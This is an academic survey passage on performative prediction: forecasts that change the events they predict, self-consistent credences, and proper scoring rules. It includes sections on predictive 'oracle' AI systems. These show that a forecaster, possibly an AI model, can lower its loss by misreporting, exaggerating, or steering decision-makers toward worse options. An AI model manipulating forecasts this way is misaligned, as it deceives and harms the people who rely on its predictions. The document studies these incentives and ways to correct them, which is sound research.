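Holding the facts fixed does not by itself lead to a self-consistent credence. The approach goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory of choice gives each state of the world the same probability whichever option a person is considering. Savage insisted that the theory applies only if the choice doesn't affect those probabilities. Konek and Levinstein give the example of someone deciding whether to turn on the oven for dinner. In the state where he eats heartily, he is better off with the oven off because he saves gas, and the same is true in the state where he goes hungry. If he ignored Savage's condition, he would conclude every evening that he should leave the oven off.

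Credences that affect the facts violate the same condition. Suppose Alice's credence in Promotion is 0.9, so that her chance is 0.1. If she weights the losses by her own credence, a credence of 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.09 and a credence of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.73. If she weights them by the chance, the two losses are swapped. The formula alone gives whatever credence Alice starts with the lowest expected loss, as it did with Emily's credences after she took the bribe. Konek and Levinstein reach ½ only by adding two premises, Deference to Chance and *luminosity*, which is their term for people being able to tell what their own credences are.

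Machine learning doesn't need these premises, because the deployer gets the data from the world. A bank that retrains its model of loan defaults uses records of which customers defaulted. Using the unaided formula would be like testing rival models on imaginary customers whose defaults the bank simulated from its current model's forecasts. The current model would have the lowest expected loss on this test, however badly it predicted real defaults.

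Alice has no such data about a single promotion. She must work out the chance from what she knows about her boss and herself, and a mistake about either can mislead her. If her credence is 0.6 but she thinks it is 0.8, she will estimate the chance at 0.5 and conclude that she is overconfident, even though her credence matches the chance.

### Causes and symptoms

Perdomo and colleagues explain that D(θ) is the distribution that results from an intervention setting the parameters to θ. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) makes the intervention explicit in the formula, defining performative risk as the expected loss given that someone sets a model's parameters to θ and deploys it. The distribution map therefore describes a model's effect on the data and leaves out anything the choice of model might merely reveal.

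Some odd cases pass this test. If a drug lowered your credence in the sentence π from 0.7 to 0.4, π would become true, because π is about that credence. Konek and Levinstein call this constitutive dependence and say their account covers it the same way it covers causal dependence.

Arrogance and Embezzlement fail the test. If a drug raised Dean's credence in his own arrogance from 0.1 to 0.9, he would be exactly as arrogant as before. His distribution map is flat, so the optimal and stable credences both equal the probability that he is arrogant. Yet in a survey, 90% of people with a credence of 0.1 would be arrogant, compared with 10% of people with a credence of 0.9. A survey of candidates under Alice's first boss would produce the same figures for promotion. A researcher would have to intervene on people's credences or know the mechanism to tell the cases apart.

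Oesterheld and colleagues use a broader response function. They call a forecast self-consistent if it equals the expert's beliefs conditional on having made it, and those beliefs can reflect what the forecast is evidence for as well as what it causes. On this reading Dean has a response function, and the evidential theory always recommends the performatively optimal credence, as they state in their appendix. They also pair the deliberational theory with stability. This works for Dean but not for Alice, because Greaves's formula lets her gain accuracy by choosing a credence that influences the outcome, which neither stability nor Joyce's version of ratifiability allows.

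The original notion of ratifiability was different. Richard Jeffrey introduced it to handle problems such as Newcomb's, in which acts are evidence about the facts but do not affect them. Brian Skyrms's *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* (1990) informally describes a ratifiable act as one that is optimal if chosen. A stable model is similar in that it is the best model for the data that result from deploying it. But because deployment affects the data, someone who treated it as an ordinary act would judge each rival model by the data that rival would produce, and would end up with the optimal model.

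### A report and a credence

The forecaster in Oesterheld and colleagues' model has two numbers, the report x and the belief f(x), and is honest if they are equal. A newspaper may print 100% because this minimizes its expected loss, while believing that the chance of a bank run is 80%. It misleads its readers, but its own belief is accurate, and it could bet on that belief.

Alice has only one credence in her promotion. If it is 0.575, she can't also have a credence equal to her resulting chance of promotion, because that would be a different credence and would produce a different chance. So a forecast that would be a misreport for the newspaper is, for her, a belief she knows is miscalibrated.

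More information could remedy the newspaper's fault but not Alice's. If the newspaper published its response function alongside the forecast, readers could work out the 80% for themselves, although they might then react differently, which would change the function. Alice already has all the information and fails to believe what it implies. So a result about dishonest forecasts doesn't automatically apply to irrational beliefs. Someone could think it wrong for the newspaper to mislead its readers and still think it rational for Alice to have the most accurate credence she can.

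The newspaper can also print nothing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* points out that the theory of performative prediction omits this option. The theory covers only what happens when some model is in use, so it can't define the effect of deploying a model compared with having none. For a believer, the nearest equivalent would be to have no credence at all, and someone who has thought about a question may not be able to do that.

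A trained model is harder to classify. People read its output as they would a report, but the output is a misreport only if the model believes something different. Oesterheld and colleagues assume that one can ascribe explicit beliefs to the AI systems they have in mind. That may be reasonable for a very capable system, but a credit model with ten inputs has nothing that would count as a private belief. Its optimal forecasts may be miscalibrated without anyone being dishonest or irrational.

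### Many predictions at once

A person can change one credence without changing unrelated ones, but a model's parameters usually affect many forecasts together. A model can therefore be stable even if none of its forecasts matches the chance of the event being forecast. Suppose a crude model has to give the same forecast x for two equally common kinds of event. Events of one kind always happen, and events of the other kind happen with chance 1 − 0.5x. The average chance is 1 − 0.25x, so the stable forecast is 0.8. Retraining will not change this forecast, even though one kind of event always happens and the other happens 60% of the time.

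A person who could tell the two kinds of case apart would be irrational to have a credence of 0.8 in both. Stability means only that no *available* model does better on the same data, so it corresponds to a rational credal state only if the model is flexible enough to give each case its own forecast.

In Imps, Emily can set each credence separately, but her credence about one child affects the chances for ten others. A distribution map allows this because the data can depend on the whole model. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) studies a narrower setting, in which each outcome depends only on the decision made about that case. If each forecast can also be set separately, each term in the total loss depends on only one forecast, so being wrong about one case can't make another forecast more accurate. Emily would then have no reason to deny that the visible child is there.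 Alice would still choose 0.575, because she trades calibration for predictability within a single forecast.

The predictors in that paper give the chance of an outcome for every decision that someone might make, much as Greaves's dependency hypotheses do. Emily can likewise believe that each child would come out with chance ½ if she were certain of the visible child, and with chance 1 if she were certain he wasn't there. These beliefs are correct whatever she thinks about the visible child, so the bribe can improve only the accuracy of her credences about what will actually happen.

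Without the restriction, even a weak influence can make an obvious falsehood worth believing if it reaches enough propositions. Suppose that Emily's credence y in the visible child has a fiftieth of its former effect, so that each of n other children comes out with chance 1 − 0.01y. If her other credences match these chances, her total expected loss is

(1 − y)² + n × 0.01y × (1 − 0.01y).

| Other children | Most accurate credence in the visible child |
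|---|---|
| 1 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.951 |
| 100 | 0.505 |
| 200 or more | 0 |

The children's mind-reading is far-fetched, but real cases may have the same structure. For instance, a person's confidence in her own abilities could slightly affect hundreds of later events.

### What the theorems can tell philosophers

The machine-learning results bear most directly on whether a rational credence exists. The boss with a cut-off at ½, who leaves Alice with no rational credence, has the same response function that Perdomo and colleagues use as their example of a problem with no stable model. They also prove that a stable model must exist if the loss is convex and continuous, the distribution map is ε-sensitive, and the set of possible models is closed, bounded and convex (so that it contains every mixture of its members). Probabilities over a finite set of possibilities form such a set, and the Brier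 loss is convex and continuous. The world can therefore create a dilemma of this sort only if chances respond abruptly to what someone believes, which qualifies Konek and Levinstein's remark that "its possible cruelty knows no bounds".

The convergence theorem applies to Promotion. Alice alternates forever between x and 1 − x only because the slope of her boss's response is exactly −1. If her chance of promotion at credence x were 0.95 − 0.9x, each move to the credence she ought to prefer would take her 10% closer to ½. So people who can't calculate a self-consistent credence can often reach one by repeatedly correcting themselves, which is more guidance than Konek and Levinstein claim to offer. These corrections can also succeed when the theorem doesn't guarantee it. Emily's do in Imps, even though the chances there can move √10/2 ≈ 1.58 times as far as her credences.

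The bound on the distance between stable and optimal models indicates how much the philosophical dispute matters in practice. If the response is linear and a belief can change the chance of its own truth by at most five percentage points, the stable and optimal credences differ by at most five points. But the bound weakens as the number of propositions grows. For Emily and 200 weakly influenced children, it is at least 2, so it doesn't rule out any credence in the visible child.

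Optimal and self-consistent forecasts may often be close, but they rarely match exactly. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a smooth response function is drawn at random from a sufficiently spread-out distribution, an optimal forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is almost never self-consistent. They also note that their result needs only one proposition, whereas the examples in which Greaves's characters knowingly adopt false beliefs involve several.

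The theorems take the loss as given and describe where each procedure leads, so they don't show which standard a rational person should meet. Perdomo and colleagues call stability a "natural, desirable property" because a stable model needs no retraining and, under their assumptions, has nearly the lowest performative risk. Konek and Levinstein would not rely on either reason, because they think a self-consistent credence is right even when another credence would be more accurate. When f(x) = 0.15 + 0.7x, for example, the only stable forecast is 0.5, which has the highest loss of any forecast. A deployer who wanted stability for the sake of a low loss would drop that forecast, but Konek and Levinstein would still say that 0.5 is the only rational credence.

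The distribution map also does not represent the evidence someone had before adopting a credence, and some of the philosophers' arguments depend on that evidence. In Carr's example, a credence of 0.79 is both stable and optimal under the machine-learning definitions, but neither definition reflects her objection that nothing the person knew beforehand supported it.

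## Why proper scoring rules stop rewarding honest forecasts

Oesterheld and colleagues consider an employer who pays an expert for forecasts and wants honest ones, which in their model means self-consistent ones. The expert knows the response function f, but the employer doesn't. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that no proper scoring rule always gives the honest report the lowest expected loss, and they work out how far the best report can be from an honest one.

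### The best report under the Brier loss

The expected Brier loss of a report x is the unpredictability of the event plus the miscalibration of the report, which simplifies to

f(x) − 2x f(x) + x².

Write f′(x) for the slope of the response at x. If the best report lies strictly between 0 and 1, a small change in x can't lower the loss, so the derivative 2(x − f(x)) − f′(x)(2x − 1) must be zero there. Rearranging gives

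x − f(x) = f′(x)(x − ½).

The left side is the gap between the report and the chance it produces. If forecasts are self-fulfilling, f′(x) is positive, so the gap has the same sign as x − ½. A best report above one half is then higher than the chance, and a best report below one half is lower, so the forecaster exaggerates. If forecasts are self-defeating, the signs are opposite and the forecaster hedges towards one half. The biased coin has a slope of 0.2 and a best report of 0.833, so the gap should be 0.2 × 0.333 = 0.067, which matches the 0.767 chance of heads. The recommended road has a slope of −0.5 and a best report of 0.575, so the gap is −0.5 × 0.075 = −0.0375 and the chance of a jam is 0.6125.

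The condition also holds at reports with the highest loss, so a forecaster can't rely on it alone. With f(x) = 0.15 + 0.7x, it holds at x = 0.5, which has the highest loss of any report.

Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, explain the incentive by comparing the forecaster to a trader. Suppose a dealer sells tickets that each pay a dollar if there is a run on the bank, with two tickets at every whole-cent price. Reporting 60% under the Brier loss is like buying the tickets priced between 50 and 60 cents, about 20 of them. Reporting 61% means buying two more at about 61 cents. A hundred times the Brier loss equals 25 minus the trader's profit in dollars.

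If f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, raising the report from 60% to 61% raises the chance of a run from 60% to 60.5%. The two new tickets are each worth half a cent less than they cost, so the trader loses about one cent on them. But the 20 tickets the trader already holds gain half a cent each, or ten cents. The trader therefore keeps buying, at a loss on every new ticket, until the report reaches 100%. If the report were below one half, the trader would have sold tickets instead and would want the run not to happen.

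### An earlier model with audits

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studied a special case in which the chance starts at p and moves towards the report x, ending at αx + (1 − α)p. The self-consistent forecast is p. The bank in the ticket example fits this model, with p = 0.6 and α = ½.

In Chan's model the employer can also audit the expert, and the expected penalty grows with the distance between the report and p. Chan proves that for every strictly proper rule and every penalty, however large, some report close to p has a higher expected payoff than p itself, unless p is 0, ½ or 1. Near p, the expected penalty and the loss from miscalibration both grow with the square of the misreport, while the gain from moving the chance grows in direct proportion to it, so the gain is larger when the misreport is small enough.

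A large penalty makes the misreport small. If the employer adds a penalty of (x − 0.6)² to the Brier loss, the best report for this bank falls from 100% to 65%. With a penalty five times as large, it falls to 61%.

Chan also considers a "reversion" model, in which a confident forecast pulls the chance towards one half. This could happen if a candidate's supporters stay at home because victory looks certain. The expert again has an incentive not to report p, but here reporting a different number is not clearly dishonest. If p is 0.8, a report of 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, so it would mislead readers who relied on it by about 11 points. Chan measures honesty by the chance before the forecast, whereas Oesterheld and colleagues measure it by the chance after the forecast, which is the one readers need. The two standards agree under the drift model.

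### Other proper rules

To cover every proper rule, let H(p) be the lowest expected loss that any report can get when the event has a fixed chance p. For the Brier loss, H(p) = p(1 − p). For a fixed report x, the expected loss is a straight line in p, because it is p times the loss if the event happens plus (1 − p) times the loss if it doesn't. If the rule is proper, no report does better than the honest one, so this line touches the curve H at p = x and never goes below it. It is therefore the tangent to H at x:

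expected loss = H(x) + H′(x)(p − x).

Gneiting and Raftery proved in 2007 that every proper rule has this form for some H that never curves upwards, and that the rule is strictly proper exactly when H curves downwards everywhere. Where H has a corner, the rule uses one of the lines that touch it there. They stated the result for scores, where higher is better, so their curve is H upside down.

Putting f(x) in place of p and setting the derivative to zero gives a condition for all smooth proper rules:

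x − f(x) = f′(x) × s(x)/k(x).

Here the *stake* s(x) = −H′(x) is how much lower the forecaster's loss is if the event happens than if it doesn't. The *strictness* is k(x) = −H″(x). When the event's chance is fixed, misreporting it by a small amount d adds about k(x)d²/2 to the expected loss. For the Brier loss, the stake is 2x − 1 and the strictness is always 2, which gives the earlier condition.

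For the logarithmic loss, the stake is ln(x/(1 − x)) and the strictness is 1/(x(1 − x)). The ratio of stake to strictness never exceeds about 0.224 in absolute value, compared with 0.5 for the Brier loss. The table shows the effect for the bank with f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, where the honest report is 60%.

| Loss | Best report | Chance of a run | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
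| Logarithmic | 82.4% | 71.2% | 11.2 points |

Under the logarithmic loss, claiming certainty about an uncertain event is never optimal, but the newspaper still has an incentive to exaggerate by 11 points.

Raising the stakes doesn't help either. If the employer multiplies all the losses by ten, the stake and the strictness both become ten times as large, and the best report stays the same.

### Honesty as a coincidence

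If a self-consistent forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is also the best report, the left side of the condition is zero, so either the slope f′(x) or the stake s(x) must be zero. A zero slope means that small changes in the forecast don't affect the event. The stake is zero when the forecaster loses the same amount whether or not the event happens, which under the Brier and logarithmic losses occurs only when the report is ½. Alice's first boss, who promotes her with chance 1 − x, gives an example of a zero stake, because her self-consistent credence is ½.

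Oesterheld and colleagues prove that these coincidences have probability zero for randomly drawn response functions, under some assumptions. The scoring rule must be strictly proper and twice differentiable, and the response functions must have continuous second derivatives. For each forecast x, the chance f(x) and the slope f′(x) must also have a joint probability density, with one finite limit on these densities for all x. No single value of the chance or slope can then have positive probability. A Gaussian process, a standard way of drawing random smooth curves, meets these conditions when restricted to curves that stay between 0 and 1.

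The stake is zero at a self-consistent forecast only if the random curve passes through one particular point. The slope is zero there only if f(x) = x and f′(x) = 0 hold at the same x, and one unknown can't normally satisfy two equations. The proof for more than two outcomes uses the same idea. The slope becomes a matrix, and the corresponding coincidence would be a change in the report that has no first-order effect on any of the chances.

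The theorem depends heavily on the assumption about densities. That assumption excludes any distribution in which the forecast has a positive probability of making no difference, so the theorem doesn't apply to someone who thinks her forecasts may have no effect. It also doesn't cover reports of 0 and 1. If f(x) = x, for example, a report of 1 is both honest and optimal. Even when the best report isn't exactly honest, it may be very close. If the slope of f is never more than 0.01, the best report under the Brier loss is at most half a percentage point from the chance.

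Oesterheld and colleagues also prove a result that needs no random functions. Take any strictly proper rule and any probability p* strictly between 0 and 1. There is then a response function whose slope is less than 1, and whose only self-consistent forecast is p*, for which some other report has a lower expected loss. The proof starts from f(x) = x, where every report is honest. Because H curves downwards, some other report p′ has a lower loss than p*. Now pull the response slightly towards p*, so that

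f(x) = (1 − α)x + αp*.

For any positive α, p* is the only self-consistent forecast. But the loss of p′ changes continuously with α, so p′ still does better than p* when α is small enough. How small α must be depends on the case. With p* = 0.6 and the Brier loss, α = ½ is small enough, as in the bank example, where the newspaper does best by printing 100%.

### How large the error can be

The condition for the best report also limits how dishonest that report can be. Suppose that the forecaster moves a best report slightly towards the chance it produces. For each unit of movement, the smaller miscalibration lowers the loss by k(x) times the gap. The movement also changes the chance of the event, and this can raise the loss by at most the size of the slope times the size of the stake. Since the report was already the best, the gain can't exceed the cost, so

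|x − f(x)| ≤ |f′(x)| × |s(x)|/k(x).

This argument also works for reports of 0 and 1, because the chance can differ from such a report only in the direction the report can move. Oesterheld and colleagues prove the same bound for any number of outcomes, provided that f and the scoring rule are differentiable at the report and the strictness is positive there.

Under the Brier loss, the error is at most half the slope of f, because the report x is never more than ½ away from ½. For example, the error reaches this limit when f(x) = 0.7 + 0.2x. The best report is then 1 and the resulting chance is 0.9, so the error is 0.1. Under the logarithmic loss, the limit is about 0.224 times the slope. Errors also tend to be larger when the report is far from one half, where the stake is larger. With n outcomes and the quadratic rule (the Brier loss for several outcomes), the error is at most the sensitivity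 of f times the distance between the report and the uniform distribution, which gives every outcome the same probability.

If the slope of f is never more than L in size and L is less than 1, there is only one self-consistent forecast x*, and the best report can't be too far from it either. The distance from x to x* is at most the distance from x to f(x) plus the distance from f(x) to x*. Because x* = f(x*), the last part is at most L|x − x*|. Therefore

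|x − x*| ≤ |x − f(x)|/(1 − L),

which under the Brier loss is at most L/(2(1 − L)). For the response 0.7 + 0.2x, the self-consistent forecast is 0.875, and the best report of 1 is exactly as far away as the bound allows. When L is below ½, this bound is tighter than the one that follows from the general theorem of Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, which is L itself. At L = 2/3 it reaches 1 and no longer excludes anything.

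Oesterheld and colleagues show that this weakness can't be avoided. Under any strictly proper rule, the best report can be almost as far as possible from the only self-consistent forecast if the slope can be arbitrarily close to 1. One function they use to illustrate the proof is

f(x) = 0.024 + 0.97x for x up to 0.8, and f(x) = 0.8 above that.

The only self-consistent forecast is 80%, which has an expected Brier loss of 0.16. Reporting 0 lowers the event's chance to 2.4% and gives the lowest possible expected loss, 0.024. That report is only 2.4 points from the resulting chance, but 80 points from the honest forecast. If the event were a bank run, depositors would be much better off with the dishonest forecast.

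### Choosing among several self-consistent forecasts

When there is more than one self-consistent forecast, an expert could report honestly and still choose which outcome to make likely. Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with a bank for which the chance of a run is

f(x) = x − 1.5(x − 0.1)(x − 0.6)(x − 0.9).

Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% all come true. The table gives the Brier loss of each and the best reports at the two ends of the range.

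| Report | Chance of a run | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.031 | 0.082 | 0.078 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.240 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 0.946 | 0.054 |

Among the honest reports, 10% and 90% score equally well under the Brier loss and 60% scores much worse, because a run is harder to predict when its chance is near one half. The loss gives the newspaper no reason to prefer a bank that probably survives to one that probably fails. If the newspaper doesn't have to be honest, it scores best by reporting that a run is certain, which makes a run 94.6% likely.

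No strictly proper rule makes the middle forecast the best honest one. Someone who reports 60% has a loss of 0.16 if there is a run and 0.36 if there isn't, so their expected loss falls as a run becomes more likely. It is 0.24 when the chance of a run is 60% and 0.18 when the chance is 90%. Reporting 90% when the chance is 90% lowers it further, to 0.09. The same reasoning works for any strictly proper rule, because the expected loss of a fixed report is a linear function of the chance of a run. If the loss falls in one direction, every self-consistent forecast in that direction is better than the middle one. If the loss is constant, the forecasts on both sides are better.

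The scoring rule determines which of the outer forecasts has the lower loss. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld show that if a rule treats p and 1 − p alike, the self-consistent forecast farther from one half always has the lower loss. They also give strictly proper rules that favour whichever outcome the designer chooses. One of these is equivalent to the Brier loss plus a fixed penalty of 1 if the event doesn't happen. The penalty doesn't change the incentives of a forecaster who can't influence the event, so the rule is still proper, but a forecaster with influence will try to avoid the penalty.

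| Honest report | Brier loss | With a charge of 1 if there is no run | With a charge of 1 if there is a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.99 |

An employer could use the charge in the last column to prevent runs. But the employer would have to know which outcome is preferable, and the charge also changes the stake for every other report, which can make dishonest reports more attractive. Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld wrote about these incentives because of proposals for "oracle" AI systems, which would answer questions but take no other actions. They worry that the most predictable futures may be very bad for people.

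### Forecasts for each possible decision

Many forecasts affect events only because somebody uses them to make a decision. In these cases, the forecaster can give a *conditional forecast*, which states the chance of the outcome for each option. Climate scientists do this when they project temperatures for several scenarios of future emissions.

A conditional forecast can be correct even when the government's social-distancing rule leaves no self-consistent unconditional forecast. The forecaster can say that many Covid-19 cases are certain without distancing and impossible with it. The government then orders distancing, and the forecast is correct. Boeken and colleagues show that a correct conditional forecast exists whenever the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision and nothing else influences both the decision and the outcome, because the outcome's chance given each option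 then doesn't depend on the forecast.

The forecaster may still have a reason to misreport. Boeken and colleagues adapt an example from Othman and Sandholm's 2010 work on forecasts for decision-makers. A decision-maker chooses whichever of two options has the higher forecast. Option A has a 0.5 chance of success, and option B has a 0.25 chance. The forecaster's loss depends only on the forecast for the chosen option, since nobody finds out how the other would have turned out.

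| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Option chosen | Chance of success | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | A | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | B | 0.25 | 0.19 |

By misreporting A, the forecaster steers the decision-maker towards B, whose outcome is easier to predict, and lowers their own expected loss from 0.25 to 0.19. This halves the decision-maker's chance of success. Unlike the newspaper's exaggeration, this misreport can't be detected from the data, because the forecast for B is exactly right and nobody tries A.

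With two options and a decision-maker who picks the one with the higher forecast, steering the choice to the worse option lowers the expected Brier loss exactly when the two chances of success are unequal and add up to less than 1. The worse option's chance is then farther from one half, which makes its outcome more predictable. The incentive to steer is therefore harmful mostly where success is unlikely. If two treatments for a serious illness save 30% and 10% of patients, the forecaster's expected loss is 0.21 when doctors choose the better treatment and 0.09 when they choose the worse one. If the options succeed with chances 0.9 and 0.75, the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

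### A general impossibility theorem

In the example above, the forecaster is honest about the option that the decision-maker chooses. Under other decision rules, misreporting that option can also lower the forecaster's loss. Suppose that the decision-maker chooses B only if the forecast for A is at most 0.4 and the forecast for B is at least 0.4. Honest forecasts of 0.5 for A and 0.25 for B lead to A, with a loss of 0.25. If the forecaster reports 0.4 for both, the decision-maker chooses B and the loss falls to 0.21, even though the forecast for B is 15 percentage points too high.

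The decision-maker cannot always prevent this by sometimes choosing at random, even though any forecast might then be tested. When Boeken and colleagues add a one-in-three chance of choosing by a fair coin toss, the honest forecasts have a loss of about 0.24, but the false ones still do better, at about 0.22.

Their theorem extends these examples to every scoring rule that meets a simple condition. For some pair of probabilities p₀ and p₁, a wrong forecast for p₁ must have a lower expected loss than an honest forecast for p₀, but a higher one than an honest forecast for p₁. The Brier loss meets this condition with p₀ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.25 and a wrong forecast of 0.4. The wrong forecast's expected loss is 0.21, compared with 0.25 for the honest forecast for p₀ and 0.1875 for the honest forecast for p₁. Under any such rule, the best report can be wrong even about options the decision-maker might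 take. This holds both when the forecasts fully determine the decision and when every option always has some chance of being chosen.

Boeken and colleagues prove this by constructing a decision-maker who picks the easily predicted option only after receiving the wrong forecast for it, and otherwise picks the hard one. A correct forecast therefore leads to the hard option and a higher loss, so the wrong forecast scores better. When every option must have some chance of selection, they mix this behaviour with random choice in proportions that rarely give an honest forecaster the easy option by luck.

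Few real decision-makers would act on a forecast only when it was wrong in one particular way. The theorem rules out a scoring rule that works for all decision-makers, so an employer who knows nothing about how people will use a forecast can't rely on any such rule. Knowing how they will use it can help. When a decision-maker picks the option with the highest forecast, for example, the forecaster with the lowest Brier loss tells the truth about the chosen option, and any false forecasts concern options nobody tries.

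## Ways to restore honest forecasting, and what honesty leaves open

An employer who wants honest forecasts of events that the forecasts affect can change the scoring rule, pay for something other than accuracy, ask a different question, or make forecasters compete. Each method requires knowledge or control that the employer may not have.

### Exponential scoring rules

When an event either happens or doesn't, a suitable proper rule can bring the best report as close as the employer likes to the chance it produces. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with an exponential rule. The gap between the two is, as before, the slope of the response times the ratio of stake to strictness, but the exponential rule makes that ratio the same small number for every report. If the event has chance p, the expected loss of a report x is

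−e^(Kx) × (1/K + p − x),

where the employer chooses the number K, and a negative loss is a payment. The stake is e^(Kx) and the strictness is K times as large, so the gap is f′(x)/K. For the bank with f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x, where the honest report is 60%, a larger K gives these results:

| K | Best report | Chance of a run | Gap | Cost of a small misreport when the chance is 75%, relative to 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
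| 10 | 70% | 65% | 5 points | 148 times |
| 25 | 64% | 62% | 2 points | about 268,000 times |
| 50 | 62% | 61% | 1 point | about 72 billion times |

The last column shows the drawback of the repair. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that nobody could pay a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents for accuracy near one half. An AI model trained with such a rule might also predict much worse near one half than near two thirds.

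Other proper rules have the same drawback. To keep the gap below ε for every response with a slope of up to L, the stake can be at most ε/L times the strictness. The strictness is the rate at which the stake changes as the report rises, so the stake has to grow exponentially, at a rate of at least L/ε. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the penalty for a given misreport must therefore vary across probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with 1/ε, even among probabilities between ¼ and ¾.

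Under the exponential rule, the stake is always positive, so the forecaster always gains if the event happens and does best by giving the highest self-consistent forecast. For the bank with self-consistent forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90%, that is 90%. A mirror-image rule would favour 10%, so to choose between the rules, the employer again has to know which outcome is better.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, such as a bank's survival, takeover or failure, no proper rule can make the error as small as the employer likes. They also prove that when L, the limit on how strongly forecasts affect the chances, is small, the error is at least a fixed fraction of L. A rough geometric argument explains why for smooth rules. The possible forecasts form a triangle, and the expected score of an honest report forms a bowl-shaped surface above it. To keep the error below ε,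 each contour line of the surface must have a curvature of at least L/ε. A contour of a bowl turns through at most 360 degrees, so a contour that curves this sharply is at most 2πε/L long. But some contour divides the triangle in half, and no curve that does so can be arbitrarily short, so ε can't fall below a fixed fraction of L. With two outcomes, the possible forecasts form a line and the contours are single points, so the problem doesn't arise.

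### Paying for calibration alone

Chan found that audits don't stop misreporting under a strictly proper rule, but they do if the employer pays a fixed fee instead. The fee gives the forecaster no reason to prefer one outcome to another, so they can earn more only by lowering the expected penalty, which is zero for an honest report and positive for any other.

The audit is the weak point because the expected penalty depends on the distance between the report and the true chance. The auditor therefore needs some evidence of the true chance, which is what the employer hired the expert to provide. Chan concedes that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as the true one. Chan also compares the fee to a human expert's salary, but doesn't know how an employer could penalize an algorithm for failing an audit.

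If the forecast concerns many similar events, their outcomes can take the auditor's place. Under the Brier loss, the incentive to misreport comes entirely from the unpredictability term. Boeken and colleagues therefore propose to score only an estimate of the miscalibration. Suppose that a forecaster gives the same forecast x for n independent events with the same chance, and that a fraction p̂ of them happen. The estimate is

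(p̂ − x)² − p̂(1 − p̂)/(n − 1).

The first term alone would be too high on average, because p̂ varies randomly around the true chance. The second term corrects for this, so the average of the whole expression is exactly (f(x) − x)², the loss that Carr considered for credences.

Two events are enough to estimate miscalibration. The estimate is the product of their errors, where an error is the outcome (1 or 0) minus the forecast. Suppose a newspaper prints 100% for two banks, each with a run probability of f(x) = 0.3 + 0.5x. Each error is 0 if there is a run and −1 if there isn't, so the product is 1 only if neither bank has a run. The probability of that is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, which is the forecast's miscalibration. If the newspaper prints 60%, the product averages zero. A single estimate is very noisy and can be negative, but the forecaster's incentives depend only on the average.

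The method works only if the two outcomes are independent. If panic can spread from one bank to the other, the average product also includes the covariance of the two outcomes, which the newspaper can lower by making runs more predictable. The method also does not work for an event that happens only once. Where several forecasts are self-consistent, they all have an expected loss of zero, so the newspaper no longer has a reason to prefer 90% to 60%, or 10% to 90%. Where no forecast is self-consistent, as with the government's sharp cut-off for social distancing, the best report is 50%, which is still 50 percentage points from the resulting chance.

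### Forecasts for each option

Conditional forecasts avoid the problem of a missing self-consistent forecast if the forecast affects the outcome's chance only through the decision. Boeken and colleagues call such an outcome *forecast-invariant*. They also prove that if the forecast can affect the outcome in another way, then for some responses no conditional forecast is correct.

Conditional forecasts can often still influence the outcomes they predict. If people read that many Covid-19 cases are certain without social distancing, some will stay at home without an order, so the chance of many cases without an order will depend on the forecast. The forecaster could also condition on how many people stay at home. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a professor who asks for a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. The forecaster can still influence the choice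 of dish, for instance by predicting a disappointing meal so that the professor orders something cheap. Dividing the options more finely leaves less room for influence but makes the list longer.

Conditional forecasts still give the forecaster an incentive to steer the decision. In the earlier example, the forecaster reports 0.2 for option A, whose chance of success is 0.5, so that the decision-maker picks option B, whose chance is 0.25. In 2011, Chen and three colleagues proposed that the decision-maker choose partly at random and divide the forecaster's loss by the probability of choosing the option it picked. An option that the decision-maker picks one time in ten then counts ten times as much when picked, so each option has the same weight in the expected loss however likely the decision-maker is to pick it, and the forecaster gains nothing by changing those probabilities.

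The decision-maker must know the probabilities exactly and must be willing to take every option sometimes. Hudson objects that people often can't commit to taking a very bad option at random, and that a machine-learning system needs enormous amounts of data to learn from options with tiny probabilities. A doctor who knows that a treatment is probably fatal shouldn't give it to one patient in a thousand to give a forecaster a reason to be honest.

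### Paying forecasters by results

The forecaster has no reason to steer the decision-maker towards a bad option if both want the same result. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that a forecaster who is paid in proportion to the decision-maker's *utility*, a number that measures how good the result is, can't do better than to report honestly. They assume that the decision-maker always takes the option that looks best according to the forecasts.

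But the forecaster may do equally well by reporting something else. In the example, a forecaster whose loss is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success only needs the decision-maker to pick A, and forecasts of 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B achieve this as well as the true ones. Boeken and colleagues fix this by adding a small proper scoring rule for the chosen option. It must be smaller than the difference in expected utility between any two options, so that a better score never makes up for a worse decision. In the example the difference is 0.25, so the employer could add one fifth of the Brier loss. Honest forecasts then have an expected loss of 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55, while steering the decision-maker to B gives an expected loss of 0.75 + 0.0375 = 0.7875.

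This method requires the most knowledge from the employer, who must be able to write down how good every outcome is and must know that no two options are nearly equal. Hudson adds that the method can fail if an outcome changes what the decision-maker wants or leaves them unable to report honestly how good the result was. Rewarding the forecaster for good outcomes also gives it a goal in the world. Avoiding such goals was part of the reason researchers proposed AI systems that only make predictions.

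### Competing forecasters

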